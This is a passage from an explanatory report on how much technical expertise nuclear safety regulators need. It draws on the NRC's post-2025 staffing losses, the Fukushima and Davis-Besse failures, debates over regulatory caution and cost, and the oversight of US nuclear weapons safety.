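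Suppose a plant loses power from the grid once every 20 years, a frequency of 0.05 a year. It has two emergency diesel generators, and each fails to start one time in 50. If both fail, the operators have a 90% chance of restoring power before the fuel overheats. The plant's engineers treat the two generators as independent, so they multiply 0.02 by 0.02 to get the probability that both fail.

An inspector then notices that both generators take fuel from the same tank, so bad fuel would stop both at once. If one in 20 generator failures has a shared cause like this, that adds 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.001, to the chance of losing both.

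| | Plant's calculation | With the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of grid power, per year | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Both generators fail | 0.0004 | 0.0014 |
| Operators fail to restore power in time | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Core damage, per year | 0.000002 (1 in 500,000) | 0.000007 (about 1 in 143,000) |

The shared tank makes this accident three and a half times as likely. That estimate gives the operator and the inspector something specific to argue about. The operator may reply that it tests the fuel every month, so the estimate of one in 20 is far too high, and the inspector can ask for the test records.

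The NRC grades a fault at a plant by how much it raised the yearly chance of core damage. An increase of less than one in a million is "green", the lowest grade, and an increase between that and one in 100,000 is "white". If the operator's mistake had caused the shared weakness and the weakness had lasted a year, the increase of five in a million would have been graded white, and the plant would have faced extra inspections. Operators often contest such grades. The NRC's analysts can redo the calculations themselves because the agency has its own risk model of every US plant, developed with Idaho National Laboratory.

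The method is weakest for rare events and for dangers left out of the model. A small final number can look more certain than it is, because it can depend as much on a guess about how a tired crew will behave as on decades of data on pumps. Even then, officials can use the calculation to see which guess to challenge.

### France and Britain

Many countries rely on a technical support organisation, an expert body that supplies the regulator with analysis and research. One of the largest was France's Institute for Radiation Protection and Nuclear Safety (IRSN), which had about 1,700 staff, roughly three times as many as the regulator it advised. IRSN studied an operator's file and usually published its opinion, and the regulator then decided.

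On 1 January 2025, France merged its nuclear regulator, ASN, and the institute that gave it technical advice, IRSN, into a single authority, ASNR. The government argued that this would speed up decisions and make better use of scarce experts as the country prepared to build new reactors. Many IRSN employees opposed the merger, and the National Assembly rejected a first attempt in 2023. The employees' main objection was that a separate institute could disagree with the regulator in public, while an expert inside the regulator has a boss who may want a particular answer. To preserve some of that separation, the merger law requires ASNR to distinguish the staff who analyse a major file from those who prepare the decision. It is too early to know whether this safeguard will work, but reviewers no longer have to pass files between two organisations.

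Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets fewer detailed technical rules than the NRC. It requires operators to show in a safety case that they have reduced risks as far as reasonably practicable. This means in practice that they must adopt a further safety measure unless its cost would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. ONR's inspectors compare the safety case with the agency's published principles and look for weaknesses in it.

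In 2009, ONR's predecessor told the French companies EDF and Areva that the computers running their EPR reactor day to day were not separate enough from those that would shut it down in an emergency. The French and Finnish regulators shared the concern. The companies eventually added a computer-free backup system to the British design.

A safety case requires the firm to explain why its design is safe, which suits new technology that nobody has written good rules for. The regulator still needs at least as much expertise as it would to check a design against detailed rules, because its officials must know enough to notice what a 1,000-page argument has left out.

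### What has happened to the NRC since 2025

In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 to reform the NRC. According to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026), the order gives the agency at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and 12 months to renew a licence, and enforces these deadlines by limiting the fees the agency can recover. A late question could therefore cost the NRC money as well as the applicant. The order also calls for the NRC to cut staff, shrink its advisory committee to the legal minimum and concentrate the committee's reviews on novel or noteworthy issues. The committee would probably still have reviewed NuScale's boron problem under these rules, but only if somebody had recognised early that it was novel.

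The commissioners' jobs have become less secure. Trump fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025, and Commissioner Annie Caputo announced her resignation the following month. Kaufman (2025) reports in *Resignation of a top US nuclear regulator seen as an attack* that critics saw the firing as an illegal test of the president's power over the agency.

Many experienced employees have also left. The NRC's personnel chief, Jennifer Golder, told the commissioners that 510 permanent employees left between January 2025 and mid-April 2026, while 59 joined. About two-thirds of those who left had retired. She said the loss of senior leaders had created a "knowledge vacuum". Total staff fell by more than 16% between July 2024 and June 2026, according to GAO figures reported by Freedom Bunker. The NRC dismissed only four people, but until January 2026 a federal hiring freeze prevented it from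 replacing most of those who chose to leave.

The NRC has since begun hiring again and says it now takes 53 days on average to fill a job. In 2025 its inspector general put the figure at 148 days, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*, though the two may not measure the same thing. Even the reduced budget for 2027 would pay for 2,606 full-time posts, more than the number of people the agency had in June, so money for salaries isn't the only obstacle. Well-funded reactor start-ups pay more, and half of the companies and other outsiders GAO interviewed had hired former NRC staff. Congress gave the agency new powers to offer bonuses and higher pay, but the NRC had awarded only 18 performance bonuses, worth $335,000 in total.

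It is less clear whether the NRC's work has got worse. Most of the people GAO interviewed weren't worried about its ability to ensure safety or to review applications on time. In September 2026 the agency approved construction of the first BWRX-300, a small reactor, in the United States. The review took 14 months, though the agency had once expected such a review to take 36. Canada's regulator had already approved construction of the same design in 2025, and the two agencies had worked on it together. Freedom Bunker, which reposted an opinion piece in favour of the reforms, treats the fast review as evidence that a smaller agency can do better, but the earlier work with Canada may explain some of the speed. It is also hard to tell from one fast review how many problems the reviewers would have found with more time.

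Commissioner Bradley Crowell thinks the NRC's speed depends on a light workload. At a Senate hearing in May 2026, he said the agency was reviewing applications more or less one at a time (EIN Presswire, *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*). He expected it to struggle once several different designs arrived together, and doubted that it had the right skills for some of them. His colleague Douglas Weaver replied that the NRC was changing how it licenses reactors, not just trying to do the old work faster with fewer people. GAO thinks it is too soon to tell whether the changes have made up for the departures. A separate review, GAO (2026), found that the NRC had carried out none of the nine recommendations GAO had marked as priorities a year earlier.

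Nilsen (2026) reports in *Trump has undermined the agency* that an internal document CNN saw in March 2026 proposed cutting annual inspection hours by 40%. Officials said the cuts would not affect resident inspectors, so they would presumably fall mostly on the visiting specialists, who are meant to provide the knowledge that generalists lack. The industry inspects its own plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, but one NRC employee told CNN that federal inspectors had found significant problems that the plants had missed.

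The NRC also plans to repeat less of the testing that other agencies have done. Under a rule it completed in October 2026, companies can reuse test data from reactor projects run by the Departments of Energy and Defense. FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* quotes NRC chairman Ho Nieh telling senators that if the Energy Department has already tested a fuel, the NRC won't recreate the tests. He did not directly explain how the NRC would judge whether the data were valid. The NRC insists that its reviews will remain independent, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule*, while opponents such as the Union of Concerned Scientists fear that the rule could bypass civilian oversight. Avoiding duplicate tests is sensible if the NRC keeps staff who can recognize a flawed test.

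AI tools may save staff some time. The NRC uses Microsoft 365 Copilot and its own tool, SimplifAI. Basia Sall, its chief data officer, said in June 2026 that AI was cutting months off licence reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). This is the agency's own claim, and the software's effect is hard to separate from the effects of new deadlines and simpler procedures. Chief AI officer Caroline Carusone describes the tools as a way to find information and reduce paperwork, and says employees must learn to check and challenge the output (FedScoop, *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*). A reviewer with 20 years' experience can do that more easily than one who has just finished an apprenticeship, but the NRC has been losing experienced staff faster than it can train new ones.

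## Has expertise in nuclear regulators prevented accidents, and what has it cost?

The NRC's loss of experienced staff is a safety problem only if expert regulators prevent accidents, which is hard to prove. The United States has had no reactor accident as serious as the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, but plant owners also changed how they worked after that accident. Meltdowns are so rare that even a country with a poor regulator can go decades without one. Investigations of individual failures provide the most detailed evidence. They found that Fukushima's regulator knew less than the company it oversaw, but also that the NRC, which had much more expertise, missed severe damage to a reactor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio.

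### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the Japanese grid. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded most of its emergency generators and electrical equipment. Three reactors melted down because the operators had no power to cool them. The owner, TEPCO, had built the plant about 10 metres above sea level, and the water reached roughly 14 metres.

The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. It relied on the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES) for technical help. According to World Nuclear News' *More manpower for Japanese regulator*, JNES dated from 2003 and did both inspections and safety analysis.

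Japan's parliament appointed the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (NAIIC), which reported in 2012. Its chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the accident a man-made disaster that people could and should have foreseen and prevented. NAIIC found that NISA, the nuclear regulator, had less expertise than the companies it regulated, and that TEPCO, the plant's operator, used its better information to delay or soften new rules. NAIIC called this regulatory capture. For example, in the early 1990s Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate oversight body, considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of all power. It decided that they didn't need to, then asked the power companies to write the justification.

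More knowledge alone probably wouldn't have prevented the accident. NAIIC found that by 2006 both NISA and TEPCO knew that a tsunami higher than the site could knock out all its power, but NISA did not order TEPCO to act. NISA had also learned from the NRC about emergency measures that American plants took after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but didn't pass them on. NAIIC thought TEPCO might have prevented the accident if it had taken the same measures.

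In 2002, a government panel of seismologists warned that an earthquake could cause a large tsunami anywhere along the ocean trench off north-east Japan. NISA rightly asked TEPCO to calculate what would happen at Fukushima. In an email that emerged in later lawsuits, a TEPCO employee wrote that the company's staff had resisted for about 40 minutes, and NISA gave way. TEPCO did the calculation in 2008 and got a height of more than 15 metres, but it didn't give NISA that figure until 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

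This was mainly a failure of independence, although a tsunami specialist at NISA might have resisted for longer than 40 minutes. NISA also had no clear legal authority to make existing plants meet new standards. Parliament gave the regulator that authority in 2012.

In the English edition of the report, Kurokawa gave a broader explanation, blaming Japanese habits of obedience and reluctance to question authority. He thought other Japanese people in the same jobs might have done no better. The Onagawa plant is a good reason to doubt this. It was closer to the earthquake and had the same regulator, but its owner, Tohoku Electric, had built it on higher ground, and it shut down safely. A firm's own engineers can make up for a weak regulator, but the public's safety then depends on which firm owns the local plant.

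Japan dealt with its nuclear regulator's independence first. The 2012 law that founded the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) aims, among other things, to solve the problems that arise when one government organisation both promotes and regulates nuclear energy. On 1 March 2014, the NRA absorbed the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, which added 384 people and brought its staff to around 1,000, according to The Japan Times' *NRA adds 384 staff from defunct agency* (2014).

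Many of the newcomers had worked for companies that build nuclear plants, so they understood plant design and operation. But The Japan Times' *Bill to bolster NRA moves forward* (2013) had reported before the merger that more than half of JNES's staff were 50 or older. Some of the most experienced were expected to mentor the NRA's existing employees. The merger therefore gave the NRA expertise quickly, but the NRA would keep it only if younger staff learned from colleagues close to retirement.

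The 17 experts who later carried out the IAEA's first review of the NRA found that it had demonstrated independence and transparency but needed to strengthen its inspections and its staff's competence, according to R&D World. Separating the regulator from the economy ministry had evidently been easier than training good inspectors. Japan had also tightened its safety requirements, but the law on inspecting plants had mostly not changed.

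A later independent review by the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) criticises "homework style" regulation, in which officials set tasks and treat a plant as safe once the operator has completed them. It contrasts this with the NRC's approach, which sets an objective, such as protecting residents in an accident, and leaves the method to the operator. This is a little generous to the NRC, which also has many detailed rules, and whose inspectors at Davis-Besse worried too little about a leak because it was below the permitted limit.

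### Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse is a pressurised-water reactor near Lake Erie. Metal tubes called nozzles pass through the six-inch-thick steel lid of the reactor vessel. The cooling water contains boric acid. In March 2002, during a shutdown, the owner, FirstEnergy, discovered that acid from cracked nozzles had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick was holding in the water, and it had begun to bulge. The NRC later made a preliminary estimate that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

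The corrosion had gone on for at least four years. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), the NRC knew about several signs of it at the time:

| Sign of a leak | Normal level | Level while the lid was corroding |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained loss of cooling water | 0.06 gallons a minute or less | 0.15 to 0.25 gallons a minute, after a repair in 1999 |
| Cleaning of the building's air coolers | Seldom | 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001 |
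| Blocked filters on the radiation monitors | New filters about once a month | Monitors clogged hundreds of times between 1998 and 2002 |

The filters also contained rust, which meant steel was corroding somewhere. FirstEnergy made cleaning the coolers a routine job. NRC inspectors described the filter problem as a distraction for the plant's staff.

The NRC allowed unexplained leaks of up to one gallon a minute. It had based this limit in 1973 on what instruments could measure, but a much smaller leak could destroy the lid. FirstEnergy later estimated that the nozzle next to the hole had leaked only 0.025 gallons a minute. An official who could read the evidence would confirm that a leak of 0.25 gallons a minute was within the limit, but to see the danger, somebody had to ask why the leak was still at least two and a half times its old level after the repair.

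A FirstEnergy official recalled showing photographs of rust-coloured acid on the reactor lid to one of the plant's two resident inspectors in 2000. The inspector didn't remember them, but told GAO he wouldn't have thought them important because he didn't know what the rust and acid might mean. Both inspectors assumed the company would clean the lid before restarting the reactor. The company recorded the cleaning as complete, but hadn't finished it.

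Other people at the NRC knew more about the danger. The agency had known since at least 1979 that boric acid could corrode reactor parts, and two plants found significant corrosion on their reactor lids in 1987. NRC staff concluded in an internal 1994 memo that a cracked nozzle could lead to corrosion of the lid. The NRC didn't treat this as urgent because some analyses suggested that corrosion would take at least six to nine years to threaten the lid's strength. But the regional inspector who oversaw the 2000 shutdown was unaware of the NRC's notices about boric acid, although the agency sent out only about six major notices a year on all subjects. The resident inspectors knew about every sign of corrosion, but nobody passed all the signs on to a specialist who might have recognised the problem.

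France and Japan took the cracks more seriously than the United States did. France required operators to remove the insulation and examine the nozzles at every refuelling. Japan replaced the lids it thought most likely to crack before finding any cracks in them, though its oversight failed badly on tsunamis.

Money and staffing were also part of the problem. The NRC's regional office had no senior engineer for Davis-Besse for about a year from 1997 and again for several months from 1999. Inspection hours nationwide fell by more than a third between 1995 and 2001. In 1999, to save money and effort, the NRC closed an office of about 33 people who studied faults across the industry, though GAO notes that this office hadn't singled out boric acid either. The NRC also gave the plant less attention because it considered FirstEnergy a "good performer", a rating that resulted partly from the inspections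 that had missed the leak.

### How the NRC let the inspection wait

In spring 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around nozzles, which could make a nozzle snap off. In August, the NRC asked the owners of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year or justify waiting. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the refuelling shutdown planned for 31 March 2002.

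The NRC had strong reasons to refuse. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked, leaking nozzles, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too. In September, NRC staff concluded that the plant failed four of the agency's five safety principles for such decisions. The NRC drafted an order to shut it down. But officials believed they needed direct proof of a leak, which nobody could get without shutting the reactor down.

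The NRC's risk calculation did little to support FirstEnergy's case, even if its estimates were right. NRC analysts estimated a 1 in 50 chance per year that a nozzle would fail and cause a serious leak. FirstEnergy estimated that such a leak would have about a 1 in 370 chance of damaging the core. Multiplying the two gives an added core damage risk of about 1 in 18,500 per year. This is over five times the NRC's limit, since the agency generally refuses a licence change that adds more than 1 in 100,000. Officials argued that the extra risk would last only seven weeks and that they had allowed higher risks elsewhere.

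The true risk was higher still because the calculation left out corrosion. NRC staff assumed that leaking water would turn to steam at once and leave dry, harmless crystals. GAO's consultants, three university engineers, thought the agency should have known from the French plants and from published tests that this assumption was wrong. NRC staff worked at the third level of competence, since they produced their own estimate. But a regulator can repeat a firm's calculation and still get the wrong answer if it accepts the firm's explanation of what is happening.

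FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February and in the meantime to reduce the reactor's temperature from 605 to 598 degrees Fahrenheit. One NRC official called the measures "window dressing". The company also offered to assign an operator to start emergency cooling by hand, which the NRC thought would reduce the risk significantly. The NRC learned only after approving the delay that this operator would also have other duties. It dropped its shutdown order and took a year to give FirstEnergy its written reasons.

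The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had largely wanted to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC disputed this, and GAO found no records that would settle the question. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS), an anti-nuclear campaign group, published an analysis claiming that NRC emails show many staff and managers worrying about safety while the agency knowingly broke its own policies. GAO's evidence is less one-sided, since some staff were concerned but none told managers that the cracks were likely to be bad enough to make a nozzle break off. Responding to GAO's draft, NRC (2004) objected that the report did not give a balanced account of the agency's actions.

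The inspectors failed because they lacked knowledge, much of which their agency already had. A lack of independence may also have affected the decision to delay. The NRC had the legal power to close the plant, but it demanded more proof than it could get. It later trained inspectors on boric acid and required more thorough examinations of reactor lids. By March 2004, it had carried out 21 of the 51 recommendations from its own review. It rejected GAO's advice to write guidance on when to shut a plant down, although the lack of such guidance had contributed to the confusion in 2001.

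### Do some inspectors notice more than others?

It is hard to tell from violation statistics whether Davis-Besse's inspectors were unusual, because the NRC only has records of the violations its inspectors found. For example, an inspector who notices 40% of violations would record four at a plant with ten, and an inspector who notices 80% would also record four at a plant with five.

*The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Feinstein, 1989) uses statistical models and data from more than 1,000 NRC inspections to estimate how often violations occurred, allowing for some that inspectors missed, including ones that lasted from one inspection to the next. Feinstein used the models to study which plants were most likely to break the rules and how detection rates varied between NRC inspectors.

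Comparing inspectors who visit the same plants can show whether a low violation count reflects a good plant or a bad inspector. If one inspector consistently records half as many violations as the others, that inspector probably notices less. The comparison is less reliable if the NRC sends its best inspectors to the worst plants. It also provides little information about violations that every inspector misses.

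In *Regulator Heterogeneity and Endogenous Efforts to Close the Information Asymmetry Gap*, Macher, Mayo and Nickerson (2011) studied inspectors of drug factories. Their work is more directly relevant to how an agency should spend its money, because they looked at specialised training, which an agency can give its staff. Like Feinstein, they had to rely on the violations that inspectors recorded.

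Neither study can show that better inspectors prevent meltdowns, because meltdowns are far too rare for this kind of analysis. More recorded violations don't necessarily mean a safer plant, since an inspector can fill a report with trivial faults. Inspectors didn't record the leak at Davis-Besse as a violation because it was within the NRC's limit, so it would have been almost invisible in such data.

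### Can an expert regulator be too cautious?

The opposite complaint is that a regulator like the NRC prevents accidents by blocking almost all activity in the industry it regulates. In June 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for an AI agency like the NRC. Blake Scholl, the founder of the supersonic aircraft company Boom, replied that an expert regulator judged only on safety stops progress.

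This criticism is more about incentives than knowledge. If the NRC approves a reactor that later melts down, everybody will know which officials signed the approval, but nobody can identify the people who breathed more coal smoke because it delayed a safe reactor for five years. Asking more questions is therefore safer for an official's career than approving the reactor, and experts can always think of more to ask.

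Congress and the White House have both tried to change these incentives. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would be efficient and would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy. In his 2025 executive order on the NRC, President Trump argued that the agency had tried to protect Americans from the most remote risks without properly considering the downsides of such caution. As evidence, the order states that only two reactors authorised by the NRC since 1978 have produced power commercially.

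Extra safety requirements can also make a plant less safe. In *Nuclear Power Regulation* (1987), Nichols and Wildavsky argued that each new safety device interacts with the rest of a plant and can create new hazards, and they criticised regulators for adding safety features wherever they could. This is a serious objection to adding equipment by rote, but it isn't an argument for less expertise, because predicting when a new valve will cause trouble requires understanding the whole plant.

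Japan shut down all its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident and burned more fossil fuel, which raised electricity prices. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) concluded that people used less energy as a result, and that the additional deaths in very cold weather outnumbered those from the accident. The shutdown resulted from poor regulation as well as caution. In 2014, 48 reactors stood idle because, as World Nuclear News put it, Japan had lost confidence in its nuclear safety arrangements. A regulator that people trusted might have been able to reopen the safest plants much sooner.

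### Why American reactors became so expensive

The strongest evidence for the critics is the cost of building reactors in the 1970s and 1980s. US regulators kept adding requirements while plants were under construction. Builders sometimes had to tear out finished pipes or cables and redo them while still paying interest on their loans. The physicist Bernard Cohen, a supporter of nuclear power, estimated in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that this "regulatory ratcheting" quadrupled the cost of a plant after adjusting for inflation.

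Later research attributes less of the rise in construction costs to regulation. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) broke down five decades of US costs in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design*. They found that "soft" costs such as supervising workers, rather than reactor hardware, caused more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building, the thick structure around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules caused only part of the increase. Workers on recent projects were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected.

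It is hard to say exactly how much of the increase regulation caused. Some supervisors are needed because the rules require a record of every weld, so a "soft" cost can still be a regulatory one. Time that builders spend waiting for an inspector also counts as low productivity. Cohen's estimate may instead overstate regulation's share, because it is easy to blame regulation for cost increases that had several causes.

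Comparisons between countries also suggest that regulation explains only part of the rise in construction costs. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that costs rose much less in France than in the United States and fell in South Korea. France and South Korea also had safety regulators, but they built the same designs repeatedly. American utilities ordered many designs from different companies, so builders had less chance to learn from the previous plant, and the regulator had to review each design afresh.

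A licence hasn't been enough to get a reactor built. In the 2000s, the NRC expected so many applications that it built a third building at its headquarters in Maryland, for nearly twice as many employees as it has now. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, calls the building a "memorial" to the nuclear revival that never came, according to the Washington Examiner's *The man leading Trump’s nuclear renaissance*. The NRC later licensed 14 large new reactors, but companies have completed only two, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Cheap natural gas and weak demand for electricity made most of the others unattractive. Critics can fairly reply that strict rules helped make nuclear power too expensive to compete with gas.

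The Vogtle project had problems with both construction and regulation. Its two new reactors cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. Construction began before engineers had finished the detailed design, and the main contractor, Westinghouse, went bankrupt in 2017. The NRC also introduced a rule in 2009 requiring new reactors to withstand the impact of a large aircraft, so Westinghouse had to redesign the building around the reactor.

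A regulator's expertise is separate from its caution. Officials need to understand a design to drop an unnecessary requirement. Otherwise, they can only apply it or ask for more paperwork. Missing a problem can also cost a company more than an inspection would. FirstEnergy spent about $640 million on repairs, operations and replacement electricity during Davis-Besse's two-year shutdown, compared with about $60 million for an ordinary refuelling. If the NRC had insisted on a full inspection of the reactor lid in 2000, the company might have avoided most of that expense.

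## Who checks the safety of nuclear weapons?

The NRC could threaten to shut Davis-Besse because a private company owned the plant and needed a licence to run it. Nobody licenses the US nuclear weapons programme. The Department of Energy (DOE) owns the laboratories and factories, contractors run them, and the armed forces hold the finished weapons. Within DOE, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) manages the weapons work. Outsiders can't examine a warhead without a security clearance, and almost everyone who understands one has worked for the government or its contractors, so the government has mostly had to find its critics among these people.

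### The limits on an accidental explosion

A modern nuclear weapon contains a hollow plutonium core surrounded by ordinary high explosive, which has to squeeze the core evenly from all sides to produce a nuclear explosion. A fire or a bullet might set off the explosive at only one point, which should blow the weapon apart without starting much of a chain reaction. In 1968, after bomber crashes in Spain and Greenland had scattered plutonium, US officials set numerical limits for new weapons.

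| Situation | Highest acceptable chance |
|---|---|
| The high explosive detonates at any one point | 1 in 1 million of a nuclear yield above 4 pounds of TNT |
| Normal storage, transport and handling | 1 in 1 billion of a nuclear explosion, per weapon over its lifetime |
| Abnormal conditions, such as a crash, fire or lightning strike | 1 in 1 million of a nuclear explosion, per accident |

A weapon that meets the first limit is "one-point safe". The limit applies once the high explosive has gone off, so a one-point safe weapon might still kill people nearby or scatter plutonium. No comparable numerical limit existed for scattering plutonium.

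The limit for normal conditions applies to each weapon. If 20,000 weapons, roughly the US stockpile in 1990, all barely met it, the chance that any would ever explode by accident would be 1 in 50,000. The limit for abnormal conditions applies to each accident, so the total risk depends on how often weapons crash or burn. The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents between 1950 and 1980. If each had involved one weapon that barely met the limit, the chance of at least one nuclear explosion would have been about 1 in 31,000. Many of the weapons in those accidents were built before the limits were set.

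Engineers can't crash a million warheads to check these figures, so they rely on the design. In newer US weapons, an electrical barrier surrounds the parts that fire the detonators. Two switches, called strong links, let power through only after they receive the right signals. Other parts, called weak links, are meant to fail early in a fire and leave the weapon unable to detonate. If each strong link fails in one accident in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both fail in one accident in a million. But one crash might crush both switches, so the failures may not be independent. The power plant's calculation about its two diesel generators has the same weakness.

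### The Drell panel

In spring 1990, the weapons laboratories recommended that the Air Force stop loading a nuclear missile called SRAM-A onto bombers on runway alert. They also wanted urgent changes to nuclear artillery shells in Europe. DOE officials told a Senate committee that all US weapons were now safe, but testimony from the directors of the three laboratories undercut this assurance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990).

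The House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists to investigate the safety of nuclear warheads. Sidney Drell had advised the government for decades, John Foster had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, and Charles Townes had won a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser. *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990) described concerns that an accident could disperse dangerous amounts of plutonium or even produce a nuclear yield. Better computers had let designers simulate an off-centre explosion in three dimensions, and the simulations showed that some warheads were riskier than their designers had believed.

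Only about half of the stockpile had the modern electrical safety system, and about a quarter used a high explosive that is very hard to set off by accident. The panel also worried about the new Trident II missile. Its warheads used the more sensitive kind of high explosive and sat around a rocket motor whose fuel could detonate. The Navy had chosen this design for range and explosive power.

The laboratories had long known about some of these problems. In 1974, Glenn Fowler, a vice-president of Sandia National Laboratories, warned the Atomic Energy Commission that older bombs on alert aircraft might not meet the safety limits in an accident. In 1980, a B-52 carrying SRAM-A missiles burned for hours at an air base in North Dakota, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from the weapons. The missiles stayed on alert for another ten years. The military knew about the danger but was reluctant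 to spend money on old weapons or take them off alert, and no outside body could order it to do either.

Ray Kidder, a physicist at Livermore, gave Congress a second opinion when it asked how much more nuclear testing was needed to make weapons safer. The question was sensitive for the laboratories, because they carried out the tests and many of their leaders opposed a test ban. In *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons and Related Nuclear Test Requirements*, Kidder called the weapons' nuclear safety record perfect, since no accident had ever caused a nuclear explosion. A perfect record over 45 years is reassuring, but it can't show that a weapon meets a one-in-a-million limit. Kidder also graded the safety of the weapons in the stockpile, and *Nuclear warhead safety* (1991) reprinted the grade sheet.

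The panel proposed a standing committee to advise on weapon safety. According to Hansard's *Nuclear weapon safety*, a British defence minister told Parliament that the committee would have a similar function to Britain's own nuclear weapons safety committee. The end of the Cold War solved much of the problem, although the Trident II warheads still sit around the missile's motor. *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, published by the Los Alamos Study Group, a campaign group usually critical of the laboratories, concluded that retirements and other changes had mostly resolved the panel's concerns.

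### How rival laboratories review each other

The US government founded the Livermore laboratory in 1952 partly to compete with Los Alamos, the laboratory that had built the first atomic bombs. For each US warhead, one of these laboratories designs the nuclear part and the other can review it. Their reviews have become more important since 1992, when the United States stopped underground nuclear testing.

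Every year, the directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia assess the weapons their laboratories are responsible for. They tell the government whether each type is still safe and reliable, and whether it needs an underground test to resolve a problem. The law requires them to use "red teams" of experts who look for mistakes in the assessment. Los Alamos and Livermore also assess each other's warheads with their own computer models. Repeating the test in this way is the third level of technical competence, and few civilian regulators could do it for a weapon.

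The reviewers have good reasons to be strict, since a laboratory that finds a flaw in its rival's design gains prestige and perhaps the next contract. But both laboratories get most of their money from NNSA, and the University of California is a partner in the companies that run them. The laboratories also learned from many of the same nuclear tests, so they may share mistaken assumptions.

In 2007, an expert panel examined a proposed Livermore warhead that the government had chosen over a Los Alamos design. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. nuclear arms policy for future is ill-defined, panel says* reports that the panel thought engineers could certify the warhead without a nuclear test, but wanted the laboratories to review its predicted reliability more intensively. The panel's chairman, Bruce Tarter, was a former director of Livermore. It is hard to find someone who can judge a warhead and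 has no connection to either laboratory.

Sandia designs most of the non-nuclear parts, including the safety switches. It also employs assessors outside the design teams to look for accidents that the designers haven't considered, such as a fire that melts the insulation between two wires before it disables the weak link. An assessor with a separate manager can criticise a design without permission from the person trying to finish it on time. But the assessors still work for the same company as the designers, and Fowler's experience suggests that even a senior Sandia official could struggle to get the military to act.

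### A board that can advise but not give orders

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in 1988, after accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and revelations about dangerous conditions at weapons plants. It oversees safety at about 100 facilities on ten Department of Energy (DOE) sites, including the factories where workers assemble and dismantle weapons. It does not oversee the design of the weapons.

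By law, the president nominates the board's five members and the Senate confirms them. They must be "respected experts in the field of nuclear safety", and no more than three may be from the same political party. The agency has about 110 staff, about 65% of them in technical jobs, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). It stations resident inspectors at five sites and covers the other five with engineers who report monthly. The inspectors' DNFSB weekly reports are a page long. The inspectors wrote 249 of these reports in the 2025 financial year, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB stayed busy during fiscal 2025, report says*.

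Much of the board's work is asking probing questions. For a planned plutonium plant at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, DOE assumed that workers would see, hear or smell a spill or fire and get out before receiving any radiation. The board pointed out that DOE's other plutonium plants didn't rely on this assumption and asked for an explanation. At Los Alamos, it found that nobody had analysed what would happen if a truck carrying radioactive material went over a cliff.

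The board's staff can also do original research. Its scientists inspected the tunnels of an underground laboratory in Nevada where NNSA sets off high explosives next to plutonium, in amounts too small or too spread out for a self-sustaining chain reaction. They found signs that the rock had moved repeatedly along faults, by perhaps 17 feet or more. An earthquake might knock equipment onto an experiment and set it off. Officials had known about the faults since at least 1989, but nobody had checked whether they were still active. DOE replied in December 2024 that NNSA was planning an investigation. Nuclear Power Daily's *Safety panel flags seismic risks at Nevada nuclear weapons lab* (2026) reports that, according to the board, DOE had still taken no substantive action.

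The NRC could have delayed a licence until it got an answer, but the board can only recommend. It publishes its formal recommendations, and the energy secretary must reply in writing but may reject them. For example, DOE rejected a 2019 recommendation on the buildings at Savannah River that handle tritium, a radioactive gas used in warheads. The board, which has the power to demand reports, then used it to ask for a yearly update on safety there. Public criticism from respected experts can embarrass a department into acting, but only if its leaders care about the board's opinion.

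### Recommendation 93-3

DOE also needs its own experts to supervise its contractors. In June 1993, the board told DOE in Recommendation 93-3 that the department had too few technically qualified people to do this. The board considered the shortage one of the most serious safety problems in the weapons complex.

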